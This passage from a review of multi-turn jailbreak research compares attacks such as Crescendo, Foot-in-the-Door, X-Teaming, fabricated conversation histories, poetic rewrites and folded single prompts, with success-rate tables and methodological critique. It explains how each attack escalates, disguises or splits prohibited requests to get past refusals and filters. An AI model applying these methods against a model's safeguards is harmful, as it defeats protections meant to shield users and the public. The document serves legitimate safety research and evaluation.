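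### Chain of Attack: moving closer in meaning

An automated attacker needs some way to tell whether a conversation is making progress. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, measure how similar in meaning each reply is to the prohibited request:

S(t) = similarity(goal, reply at turn t)

The attacker model first drafts a series of messages. After each turn, the program measures how close the target's reply is in meaning to the prohibited request. It compares this score with those of the previous reply and of the reply the target gives to the same message without any earlier conversation. If the new reply is closer to the request than both, the conversation is helping and the program goes on to the next turn. If it is less close than both, the conversation is hindering the attack and the program goes back a turn. Otherwise it rewrites the current message. A separate judge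 decides whether the attack has succeeded, since a reply can be close to the request in meaning without containing the prohibited information.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on five models with two sets of 50 requests. It had a higher success rate than PAIR in nine of the ten comparisons. On the first set, it succeeded on 68% of requests against PAIR's 60% with GPT-3.5, and 28% against 10% with Llama-2. In the tenth comparison, on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 100% and the method on 96%. Sending the draft messages exactly as planned succeeded on only 28% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 4% with Llama-2, well below PAIR's single prompts. Using several turns was therefore no advantage in itself, at least with these plans. The gain came from adjusting the messages, though the adjusted version also had more chances to succeed.

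Most successful attacks took about three turns. Yang and colleagues observed that the method tended to turn into a single-message jailbreak on the more openly harmful requests. The same group reused the name in a later paper (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), subtitled *Hide Your Intention through Multi-Turn Interrogation*.

### Foot-in-the-Door: small agreements first

In a psychology experiment from 1966, people who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving were later much more willing to accept a large, ugly one. Russinovich and colleagues had noted that Crescendo resembles this foot-in-the-door effect. Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Foot-In-The-Door*, built an attack around it. (*Foot In The Door* (2024), an earlier paper that explains jailbreaks by people's tendency to stay consistent, also calls its attack FITD.)

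The attacker model writes a series of questions, each slightly more harmful than the last. If the target refuses one, the program removes that question and checks the previous reply. If that reply was more cautious than its question called for, the program asks the target to revise it to match the question. Otherwise, the program inserts a question halfway between the last one answered and the one refused.

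Averaged across GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five small open models, the attack succeeded on 94% of JailbreakBench's 100 requests and 91% of 80 HarmBench requests, with three attempts per request. For GPT-4o, the paper gives 88% and 84% in its results table but 93% and 90% in its text. ReNeLLM, which uses single nested prompts, came second with averages of 75% and 61%, ahead of the other two multi-turn attacks.

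When Weng and colleagues also removed the two responses to refusals and the prompt that asks the model to revise a reply, success on JailbreakBench fell from 98% to 59% on one Llama-3 model and from 92% to 75% on another. Escalation alone thus accounts for much of the success, and the removed steps account for most of the rest.

Other experiments by Weng and colleagues fit the psychological explanation less well. If small early agreements lower resistance, removing them should weaken the attack considerably. But when they shortened recorded conversations, they found that the later questions contributed more to success. The attack stayed effective without its mildest questions if the remaining ones still escalated gradually, but did much worse when it jumped from mild questions straight to the final one. They take this as evidence for gradual escalation. The results would also fit a model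 that simply tends to continue the text immediately before the request, whatever it agreed to at the start.

They also pasted whole conversations, including the replies, from one model into another. Conversations recorded with a Llama-3.1 model worked on 70% of requests with GPT-4o-mini, and those from GPT-4o-mini worked on 85% with a Mistral model, compared with 95% and 96% for attacks adapted to these two targets. The attack therefore kept most of its effect when the target had written none of the earlier replies, which counts against the idea that a model must have made the small agreements itself. As in the attack by Li, Guo and colleagues, a transcript that looked like the target's own earlier conversation could be enough.

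### ActorAttack: coming at the subject sideways

ActorAttack, from 2024, approaches a prohibited subject through people and things connected with it. Its attacker model lists several of these "actors" and plans a series of questions leading from each one towards the goal. With the puzzle assistant, the actors might be the editor, the dictionary the newspaper uses and a reader who complained about last week's word. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, ActorAttack succeeded on an average of 59% of requests from JailbreakBench and 55% from HarmBench.

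In *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, a review of multi-turn attacks that includes some experiments, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested the two parts of this method on three larger models. Going from one actor to five raised the success rate, though each extra actor added less than the one before. Removing the worked-out line of questions lowered the success rate substantially. They conclude that the reasoning within each conversation contributes more than the variety of actors. However, an attack counted as successful if any of its conversations worked, so the effect of variety is hard to separate from the effect of more tries.

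### X-Teaming: several attacker models

X-Teaming, from 2025, divides the attacker's work among several models, which plan the conversation, write the messages, check the replies and rewrite messages that don't work. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues ran it in three versions on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, with seven turns per conversation and the same number of retries. The simplest version followed one fixed plan. The next chose from a pool of plans by their scores. In the last, an attacker model chose what to do based on the whole conversation.

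| Target | One fixed plan | Plans chosen by score | Attacker model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

The success rate rose with each version on every target. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues point out that the versions differ in several ways, so the table can't show which change was responsible. But a fixed plan achieved more than half of the full method's success on all four models, whereas in Chain of Attack's tests the fixed plan achieved less than half on most models. Perhaps a strong modern attacker model, in this case DeepSeek-V3, can write a plan that needs less correction. Gemini 3.1 Flash, the newest target, was clearly the hardest to jailbreak, but the attack still succeeded on nearly half the requests.

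### SEMA: a trained attacker

The attacks above mostly use general-purpose models with instructions on how to attack. SEMA, from 2026, trains its attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for getting past the target's safeguards. MasterKey had done something similar for single messages.

Training an attacker to hold conversations is also difficult because a reward given only at the end doesn't show which messages contributed to the result. An opening question may be useful even if the reply to it is harmless. TROJail, another attack from 2026, also rewards intermediate steps. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues classify SEMA but don't test it, so they report no success rate to compare with X-Teaming's.

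### Four ways to organise an attack

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 45 multi-turn methods. They counted methods that use at least two messages and two replies from the target, or several coordinated conversations, but not single prompts that contain an invented dialogue. This definition excludes the 2023 privacy attack.

They sort the methods by how the attacker pursues the goal across messages. A method can have several labels, so the numbers in the table add up to more than 45.

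| Type | With the puzzle assistant | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating the dialogue | The player's questions move gradually from puzzles in general to tomorrow's word | 40 |
| Revising the strategy | After the assistant avoids a question about the theme, the player switches to asking for a practice puzzle | 32 |
| Branching into parallel conversations | The player continues one opening in several directions, drops those that stall and uses what worked in the others | 8 |
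| Splitting the goal across sessions | The player gets the theme in one conversation, the first letter in another and the length in a third, then works out the word | 3 |

Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorAttack, X-Teaming and SEMA all belong to both of the first two types. Foot-in-the-Door counts only as escalation, although it also changes its questions after a refusal. Two reviewers agreed on 40 of the 45 assignments before discussing the rest, and most of their disagreements were about whether a method revised its strategy during the attack or whether its branches were coordinated. Because one label covers 40 methods, the classification is more useful for identifying rare types of attack than for distinguishing between common ones.

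The label for revised strategies is also broad enough to include methods that follow a schedule fixed in advance, on the grounds that the attacker has planned the strategy explicitly. Branching covers some automated tree searches and a collection of attacks by human testers. One of the tree searches, Tempest, explores many conversations at once and passes on any partial compliance it finds. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues call TAP the standard example of branching, but TAP searches for single prompts and isn't among their 45 methods.

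Attacks that split the goal across sessions differ most from the rest. In one, the attacker divides a prohibited program into functions, has a model write each one separately, and assembles the results elsewhere. No conversation therefore has to escalate, and no message has to build on an earlier reply. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested neither these attacks nor the branching ones, because they found no implementations whose parts they could switch off one at a time.

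## Why several steps were thought necessary, and what single prompts showed

Researchers who attack models through long conversations or elaborate prompts usually explain why the extra effort is worthwhile, but they often conflate two claims. The first is that the effort is necessary because no single, simple prompt would work any more. The second is that extra turns or layers make an attack more likely to succeed or reduce the resources it needs. One simple prompt that works is enough to disprove the first claim for a given model, but disproving the second takes a fair comparison of success rates and resources used.

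Few papers claim that jailbreaks strictly require several steps. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They write that newer successful jailbreaks "require multi-turn interactions", complex optimisation or highly curated prompts that combine several techniques. This claim still allows for some single prompts, and they make it when introducing their own attack, which needs none of the three.

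*SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of test conversations, describes some attacks as "impossible in single-turn scenarios". One of its examples is a conversation that drifts from sport to competition, then to aggression in matches, and finally to justifying real violence. Such a drift needs several turns by definition, but an attacker may be able to get the same output another way.

In their 2023 paper on a privacy attack, Li, Guo and colleagues wrote that previous attacks "cannot extract any personal information" from ChatGPT. They seem to have meant the direct questions that researchers had used on older models. Their own results contradict even this narrower claim, since direct questions recovered 7 of the 88 Enron email addresses when they allowed five answers per name.

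Most other papers claim only that added steps or complexity help, not that they are necessary. Liu and colleagues inferred that a more complex structure made prompts stronger, and Russinovich and colleagues reported that Crescendo succeeded more often than its rivals. In that comparison, a single-message attack still worked on GPT-4 at least once for most requests.

A more recent example is *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark that reports gains of up to 44.8% when six-turn conversations replace single prompts. That figure comes from the five categories of request in which single prompts had done worst, where almost any other method would probably look better. The single prompts also all came from one program, so others might have done better.

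Some papers argue for studying conversations but don't claim that attackers need more than one prompt. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) points out that single-prompt attacks test whether a bypass exists but can't show how a model's safety changes during a conversation. According to *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), earlier single-prompt work left open whether conversations expose a different kind of weakness. Both points hold even if a single prompt can jailbreak every model.

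### Models refused direct requests and known templates

*SafeDialBench* attributes the move to multi-turn attacks mainly to better refusals. Models had learned to refuse harmful requests made in a single direct prompt, and fixed prompts could not adapt. Models had certainly improved, since most forum prompts stopped working after OpenAI's November 2023 update.

When a model refuses a known template, the attacker needs a different prompt, but not necessarily one with more steps. GCG showed this in July 2023, four months before DeepInception and ReNeLLM, using computed strings that involve no story, role or conversation.

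Researchers who preferred readable prompts had two objections to such strings. The first, noted by Ding and colleagues, was that searching for the best string can take a very long time. GCG did need thousands of times as many queries as PAIR. The second was that the search depends on the model's internal probabilities. An attacker can still compute a string on an open model and then try it on a closed one, so *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, goes too far when it concludes that the technique doesn't apply to closed models. Yu, Lin and colleagues transferred strings this way when they compared GCG with GPTFuzzer, although the strings did worse than the best forum prompts. Layered prompts therefore took less computation and were easier to use in 2023, but they weren't the only way past a model's refusals.

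Adversarial poetry is stronger evidence because it needs neither a search nor access to the model's internals. Bisconti and colleagues rewrote prohibited requests as short poems that use metaphor and end with an instruction. A player might send the puzzle assistant a few lines of verse about a locked drawer in an editor's desk and finish by asking it to name the word inside.

They first tested 20 handwritten poems on 25 models from nine companies, with one attempt per poem. The average success rate was 62%, but it varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe reply to all 20 poems, Claude Opus 4.1 to seven, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano to none.

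There is no matching figure for the same requests in prose, so the 62% doesn't show how much the verse contributed. A second experiment measured this by testing 1,200 requests in both prose and verse on every model. The requests came from AILuminate, a benchmark by the MLCommons consortium, and a language model turned them into verse. The table shows the share of replies that the judges marked unsafe for six of the companies.

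| Company | Plain request | Same request in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Three open-weight models judged the replies, and people checked a sample of their verdicts. The judges counted a reply as unsafe if it engaged willingly with a harmful request, even without giving usable instructions. This probably raises the rates in both columns, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. For most of the models tested, changing the style of a request was enough, without a conversation, persona or nested scene.

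The word "universal" in the paper's title is too strong, though. On Claude Haiku 4.5, rewriting prompts as verse lowered the share of unsafe responses from 2.3% to 0.6%. Some smaller models resisted better than larger ones from the same company, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have failed to interpret the metaphors. On the most resistant models, the rates are so low that a few mistakes by the judges could account for much of them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a simple prompt could reliably get past those models. It also covers only models available in 2025.

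The results from Bisconti and colleagues are evidence against the need for several layers or turns. They don't show that an attacker can do without any framing, because poetry is still a disguise. The study also did not separate the effects of metaphor, metre and narrative.

### Filters checked one message at a time

An attacker can also use several turns to keep any single message from looking harmful. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) proposes breaking a harmful question into loosely related sub-questions that are each less harmful, then asking the model to combine or invert its answers. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) likewise argues that spreading instructions over several inputs exploits safeguards that assess each input separately.

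This is a good reason to expect several steps to work better than one against a filter that reads only the latest message. Russinovich and colleagues add that developers can block a known single prompt with an input filter, whereas Crescendo's messages look like ordinary questions.

However, a single message can also omit the prohibited request. *Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo, Li and Kankanhalli, 2025) used one fixed prompt that has the model think up questions it should refuse and then answer them. The prompt contains no harmful question, so a filter that looks for harmful words in the input would probably let it through.

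They sent the prompt to each model 100 times, asking for ten such questions and answers each time. More than 90 of the 100 attempts succeeded on Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. An attempt counted as a success if the judge, Llama Guard 4, flagged at least one of the ten answers as unsafe. Under that rule, if each answer independently had only a 20% chance of being unsafe, 89% of attempts would still succeed. The total number of unsafe answers is more informative, and it was also high. Of the 1,000 answers requested from each model, the judge flagged 853 from GPT-4.1, 752 from Grok 4 and 601 from Claude Opus 4.1.

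The method's main limitation is that the model chooses the questions, so it is of little use to someone who wants a particular answer. Guo and colleagues partly addressed this by naming a broad topic in the prompt. Grok 4 had produced nothing unsafe about elections in the original test, but when the prompt named that topic, 77 of 100 answers were both unsafe and about elections. For Claude Opus 4.1, tested with a different topic, only 27 were both unsafe and on topic. They didn't test whether the method could answer a specific question, which is what most other jailbreaks try to do, and they acknowledge that some of the answers lacked specific detail.

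OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted the prompt. When Guo and colleagues removed the part that asked for unsafe questions, both models still often refused, so they may have been reacting to the prompt's unusual form more than to its purpose. Several weaker models also produced little unsafe content, mainly because they couldn't follow the instructions. Llama 3.3-70B, for example, wrote only harmless questions.

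The prompt takes only one turn, but it defines a set of invented operations, some of them meant to distract the model from its safety training. Guo and colleagues found that removing its harmless questions made little difference, but they didn't test it without the operations, so it's unclear whether a simpler prompt would have worked as well. The results do show that an attacker can hide harmful intent from an input filter in a single turn.

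Output filters are a separate obstacle. In preliminary tests on several public chat websites, Guo and colleagues saw complete unsafe replies appear and then vanish within seconds, presumably because a filter had checked them. Hiding the request doesn't help much against a filter that checks the answer, however many turns the attacker uses.

### Models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies

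Crescendo relies on a model's tendency to continue in line with its earlier replies, which *SafeDialBench* calls "coherence pressure". A conversation seems the obvious way to get earlier replies that lead towards the attacker's goal.

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, by two of Crescendo's three creators, later showed that an attacker can make up the earlier turns of a conversation. In its Context Compliance Attack, the attacker submits a false history in which the assistant has already discussed the subject and offered to say more, then accepts the offer. In the puzzle example, the player would submit a transcript in which the assistant has described tomorrow's theme and asked whether to reveal the word, then answer yes.

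Like the 2023 privacy attack, Context Compliance works because many services for programmers accept whatever conversation history the user sends. But it uses only the false history, without a known jailbreak or an invitation to guess.

The researchers tried it on 18 models and 11 tasks, with up to five attempts at each task, and checked the replies by hand. It worked on at least some tasks with 16 of the models, usually at the first attempt. With Llama-3.1 it worked on all 11 tasks, and with o1 on six. The paper gives no results for plain requests, and some models might have written things like the fight scene or the profanity-filled rant if asked directly. But that can't explain the successes on tasks such as weapon instructions, which current safeguards are clearly meant to block.

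The two models that resisted completely were both versions of Llama 2. Russinovich and colleagues had earlier used Crescendo by hand on the larger one, Llama-2 70B, and succeeded at all ten tasks they tried, several of which also appear in the later test. So real conversations worked on this model where a false history didn't, which is some evidence that live turns can have an advantage. But the attackers could also adapt to each reply and edit a message after a refusal, and this may explain the difference as much as the model having written the replies itself.

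The results for the other 16 models show that the model doesn't have to write the earlier replies itself for the attack to work. This refutes the assumption that the attacker has to persuade the model gradually. It doesn't refute the idea that models stay consistent with what came before, since the attack depends on it.

*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* proposes two remedies. The company can keep the conversation history on its own servers, where users can't alter it, though storing every user's history is expensive. Alternatively, it can cryptographically sign each history and reject any that someone has changed. Neither remedy would stop Crescendo, because its conversation history is genuine. They also wouldn't easily protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs it controls the whole input. The paper suggests building the signature check into such models, which would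 require changing how they process input.

### People who conversed got past defences that had stopped automated attacks

The best-known evidence for multi-turn attacks comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study in which experienced, paid testers attacked versions of Llama-3-8B protected by four recent defences. RR and CYGNET alter the model's internal activity to interrupt harmful output. LAT trains the model against attacks on its internal states, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

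The testers used an ordinary chat window. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, up to three testers worked separately for at most half an hour each. The researchers compared their results with those of six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and GPTFuzzer, each of which delivers a single prompt.

| Defence | Human testers | Best automated attack | At least one of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
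| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's main claim is that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. In the table, this is true of LAT and CYGNET. People succeeded on about half the requests against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. CYGNET's zero rates for automated attacks come from its developers' paper, and Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human result because the set-ups may have differed.

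Even so, the gap for RR and LAT is very large. Judging doesn't explain it, because human successes had to satisfy GPT-4o and two people, while automated ones needed only GPT-4o and one person. The study shows that passing the usual automated tests didn't make these defences safe against a skilled person.

The human testers' results are much weaker evidence that the turns themselves made the difference. The testers could try one idea after another for half an hour and change how random the model's replies were. About 92% of their successes took more than one turn, but nobody had asked them to try to succeed in one. Li, Han and colleagues caution that the results are not a "one-to-one comparison" with automated attacks.

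The testers labelled each success with its main tactic, and these labels also suggest that much of their success didn't depend on gradual escalation. Against RR, they labelled 32 of 124 successes as a series of harmless-looking turns that add up to a harmful request, the tactic closest to Crescendo. They labelled 40 as direct requests and 28 as obfuscation, such as hiding harmful content among symbols or synonyms. An attacker can use either of these last two tactics in a single message, although the testers must often have used them over several turns, since few successes took only one.

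Conversation could also make the attack harder. Testers reported that once the LAT model started refusing, it was very hard to get it to cooperate again, and that a single garbled reply from RR forced them to restart or go back. A model's tendency to stay consistent applies to refusals too. An attacker can avoid this problem by sending each attempt in a new conversation.

The study produced a public dataset of 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 messages from the testers, an average of about 5.4 per conversation. Li, Han and colleagues suggested that future work might condense such conversations into one turn to see whether multiple turns were needed.

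### Folding a conversation into one message

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) converts whole conversations into single prompts with a method called M2S, for multi-turn to single-turn. GPTFuzzer had made a similar change to two-turn templates. M2S places the user's messages in order inside one prompt, using one of three fixed layouts, and leaves out the assistant's replies. A player would send the puzzle assistant the questions about editors, anniversaries and clues in one message, ending with the request to fill in the squares.

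The table shows the share of the 537 conversations that succeeded. The last column uses the best result of the three layouts for each conversation.

| Target | Original messages, sent turn by turn | Weakest layout | Strongest layout | Best of three for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2% | 63.1% | 70.6% |
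| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 95.9% |

Ha and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the folded prompts beat the originals on every model by up to 17.5 points, but there the folded version had three attempts and the original had only one. With one attempt each, the folded prompts did better in six of the twelve model-layout combinations and worse in the other six. On Llama-3-70B, all three layouts did worse than the original. It is fairer to conclude that folding usually preserved most of an attack's success and sometimes increased it.

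The folded prompts did worse by a stricter measure. The success rates count any reply that scored at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only replies with a perfect score count, the folded version beat the original in two of the twelve combinations, one of them by 0.2 points. Putting everything in one message may have led models to answer each part more briefly or less completely.

The comparison also used replayed conversations rather than live ones. The public dataset leaves out the models' replies, so Ha and colleagues had to send the testers' recorded messages to new models regardless of how those models answered. A tester talking to GPT-4o would have adjusted the later messages, and might well have succeeded more than 71.5% of the time. The scoring may also have favoured the folded version, because the judge saw only the last reply of each original conversation but the entire answer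 to a folded prompt.

M2S shows that an attacker often doesn't need separate turns to deliver an attack. It doesn't show that an attacker can find one without them, because each folded prompt came from a conversation in which a skilled person had already discovered what worked on some model. Others can then reuse the result as a single message, at an average of about 1,100 tokens instead of 2,700.

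M2S also keeps the layered content. All the preparatory questions remain in the prompt, so later answers can still build on earlier ones within one long reply, as in SequentialBreak. But some tactics depended on real turns. Prompts that told the model to continue from its own refusal tended to lose their effect when folded into a single prompt, presumably because the model had not yet refused.

Ha and colleagues also ran the prompts through Llama Guard 3, a filter, which rated 66.1% of the original conversations safe, but only 57% to 59% of the folded prompts in any one layout. The paper reports that folded prompts get past filters more easily, but this is true only when the best of the three layouts is counted for each prompt, which raises the figure to 71%. The original conversations' advantage over any single layout fits the argument that spreading a request over several messages makes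 it harder to detect.

M2S doesn't explain the gap that Li, Han and colleagues found. Ha and colleagues tested the folded prompts on four ordinary models and one filter, but not on any of the four defences that the human testers had broken. It is still unknown whether a folded conversation would also get past RR, LAT or CYGNET, which had almost always stopped automated single prompts.

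## What the extra turns contribute in controlled comparisons

An attacker who sends more messages has more chances to succeed, so comparing a conversation with a single prompt usually means comparing many attempts with one. Repetition alone can raise the success rate from p for one attempt to 1 − (1 − p)^K for K independent attempts.

Suppose the newspaper's puzzle assistant gives away tomorrow's word in 5% of its replies, regardless of what the player says. A player who sends ten messages has a 40% chance of getting the word, and a player who sends fifty has a 92% chance, even though the earlier messages don't make the later ones more likely to work.

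When some requests are more likely to succeed than others, this formula gives an upper limit on the share that succeed at least once. If half the requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half never succeed, the average is still 5%, but only 33% of the requests succeed at least once in ten attempts and 50% in fifty, because repetition doesn't help with requests that the model always refuses.

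### Five turns or five attempts

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) describes a program in which an attacker model rewrites a request from AdvBench and sends it to the target. If the target refuses, the attacker model uses the refusal to write a follow-up in the same conversation. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the program succeeded on 35% of requests with one turn and 86% with up to five. The paper concludes that long conversations seem to weaken a model's defences.

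Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so the improvement is no larger than repetition alone could produce. Because requests differ in difficulty, five unrelated attempts would probably fall somewhat short of 88%, so the conversation may have contributed something. The attacker model also uses each refusal to revise its approach, as PAIR does, which could improve its later messages even if the target never received the earlier ones. Reddy and colleagues could have separated these effects by sending the follow-ups in new conversations, but they compared only different limits on the number of turns.

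### The same text in one message or several

A researcher can give both formats the same number of attempts by sending exactly the same text in each. Gibbs and colleagues did this with coded requests in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. In the puzzle example, the player would tell the assistant that "teapot" means "solution" and "garden" means "tomorrow", then ask for the garden's teapot. The player could send all of this in one message, or send each pair of words separately and ask the question last.

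One comparison covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with 382 hand-labelled cases that each paired a single-message attempt with a multi-message one. Excluding ambiguous replies, the success rate was 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for attacks divided into several.

The two formats often succeeded on different requests. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split across turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message, and none worked only when split. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that developers should test models in both formats, since protection against one doesn't guarantee protection against the other.

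That is sensible advice, but the researchers ran each prompt only once per format, so some of these differences are probably chance. If prompts worked half the time in either format, two-thirds of those that succeeded at least once in a pair of runs would succeed in only one format. The imbalance on Claude 3 Opus is harder to explain this way, but its percentages would fit as few as 12 successful attacks, including five that worked only when divided and one that worked only as a single message. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. The researchers acknowledge that random variation could affect the size of the differences, but they doubt that it explains all of them.

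Dividing the message also made the code harder to follow. Six of the eight models understood fewer of the divided requests than of the single messages. Among the requests that models understood, the success rate was 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for divided ones. This suggests the divided format might do better on models that can follow it. However, this filtering leaves different requests in each group, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

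The experiment's early messages contain only pairs of words, and the later ones don't respond to anything the target has written, so it provides little evidence about attacks like Crescendo. The experiment measures the effect of dividing a text across messages, which was small on average. Ha and colleagues did the reverse, combining real conversations into single prompts, and also found that attacks usually kept most of their success.

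### Five attacks with equal budgets and judges

For MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in one framework: Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, a later version of ActorAttack. They gave every attack the same attacker model, tested it on the same 159 requests and limited each conversation to five turns. The larger of two budgets allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target per request, including retries and restarts. The smaller allowed ten, and the attack could not restart with a new plan.

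Each attack used its own judge to decide when it had succeeded. The researchers then checked the replies with three sets of judging instructions from the original papers and counted a success only if all three agreed. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-4o, own judge, large budget | GPT-4o, three judges, large budget | GPT-4o, three judges, small budget | GPT-5, own judge, large budget | GPT-5, three judges, large budget | GPT-5, three judges, small budget |
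|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 37.7% | 25.2% |

On GPT-4o, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree, and reducing its budget as well did not change the rate further. ActorBreaker depended much more on its budget, and its rate under the three judges fell by more than half when it could no longer switch to a new actor after a failure. Crescendo ranked fourth of the five attacks by the attacks' own judges but first under the strictest conditions. On GPT-5, it reached only 18.3%, and X-Teaming had the highest rate at 25.2%.

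More attempts don't always help as much as the formula suggests. In tests scored by the same five-point judge, Crescendo succeeded on 24.8% of requests to GPT-5 with ten exchanges, 25.2% with 20 and 24.1% with 50. Ten exchanges seem to have been enough for the requests on which Crescendo could succeed, and GPT-5 apparently almost always refused or deflected the rest.

The 17.6% probably underestimates what Foot-in-the-Door can do. Weng and colleagues designed it to escalate through twelve levels, with three attempts at each request, and it needed an average of 16 queries. Five turns leave much less room for gradual escalation. The judge can also affect when the conversation ends. If a program stops as soon as its judge reports a success, a lenient judge may stop it at a partial answer that a stricter one would have rejected.

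Even so, much of the original 86.8% evidently depended on the judge. In the small-budget test, Foot-in-the-Door had less than half as many successes under Chain of Attack's judge as under its own. Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges written for a particular attack may be tailored too closely to it. Their stricter count is also imperfect, because GPT-4o applied all three sets of judging instructions and may have made the same mistakes with each.

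To find out why some attacks did better, the researchers started with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with the corresponding part of another attack. Changing how the attacker wrote its messages made the largest difference. The rules for rewriting a failed message, and for deciding when to retry or move on, had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, both write each message after reading the target's last reply, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance and revise them if something goes wrong. This suggests that being able to respond to the target is an advantage of multi-turn attacks. But the attacks also give their attacker models different instructions and examples, which may explain some of the difference.

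The success rates of the two leading attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, varied considerably across newer models. With up to 20 exchanges scored by the five-point judge, Crescendo succeeded on 63% of requests with Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 40% for X-Teaming. On Grok 4.1 Fast, X-Teaming led by 62% to 50%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, X-Teaming succeeded on only 3% of requests, compared with 31% for Crescendo. A low success rate for one multi-turn attack is therefore poor evidence that a model resists others.

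MT-JailBench shows how much of the reported success of multi-turn attacks depends on budgets and judges. It compares these attacks only with each other, not with a single-prompt attack under the same conditions, so it can't show how much the extra turns contribute.

### Escalating instead of repeating

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested more directly whether planning a conversation helps an attacker. Using the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, they compared a single direct request with two strategies that could take up to ten turns. In one, the attacker slightly reworded the request after each refusal. The other was Foot-in-the-Door's gradual escalation.

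| Target | One direct request | Repeated, reworded requests | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

On every model, escalating the request helped far more than repeating it, which barely helped at all. If ten attempts each had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. On GPT-4o, repeating the request succeeded in only 18% of cases, so the attempts were clearly not independent. Escalation must have contributed something that minor rewording didn't.

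The judge makes it difficult to say how much the extra turns contribute. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues used GPT-4o with JailbreakBench's judging instructions and counted a score of at least 4 out of 5 as a success. Weng and colleagues also used GPT-4o with an evaluation method taken from JailbreakBench, and MT-JailBench found the judge adapted from their work very permissive. One version gives a score and the other only a verdict of safe or unsafe, but they may well share a weakness.

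If a stricter judge rejected half the escalation successes on GPT-4o, the success rate would fall from 71% to about 36%, still twice the 18% for repetition. If it rejected the same proportion as MT-JailBench's three judges did, about 14% would remain, slightly less than for repetition. A stricter judge would presumably reject some of the repeated requests' successes too, so escalation might still have the higher rate. Grading both sets of replies with the same stricter judge would show whether it does.

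The comparison also put repetition at a disadvantage. Refusals stayed in the conversation and probably encouraged more refusals, whereas Foot-in-the-Door deletes a refused message before trying something else. A fairer test of repetition would send each new wording in a separate conversation, as PAIR does, and let the attacker change more than the wording.

A second experiment kept the number of turns the same and varied the order of the preparatory questions, which were labelled by how harmful they were. The questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild throughout, or came in random order. The experiment used seven open models and 50 final requests from AdvBench.

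| Target | Steadily more harmful | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
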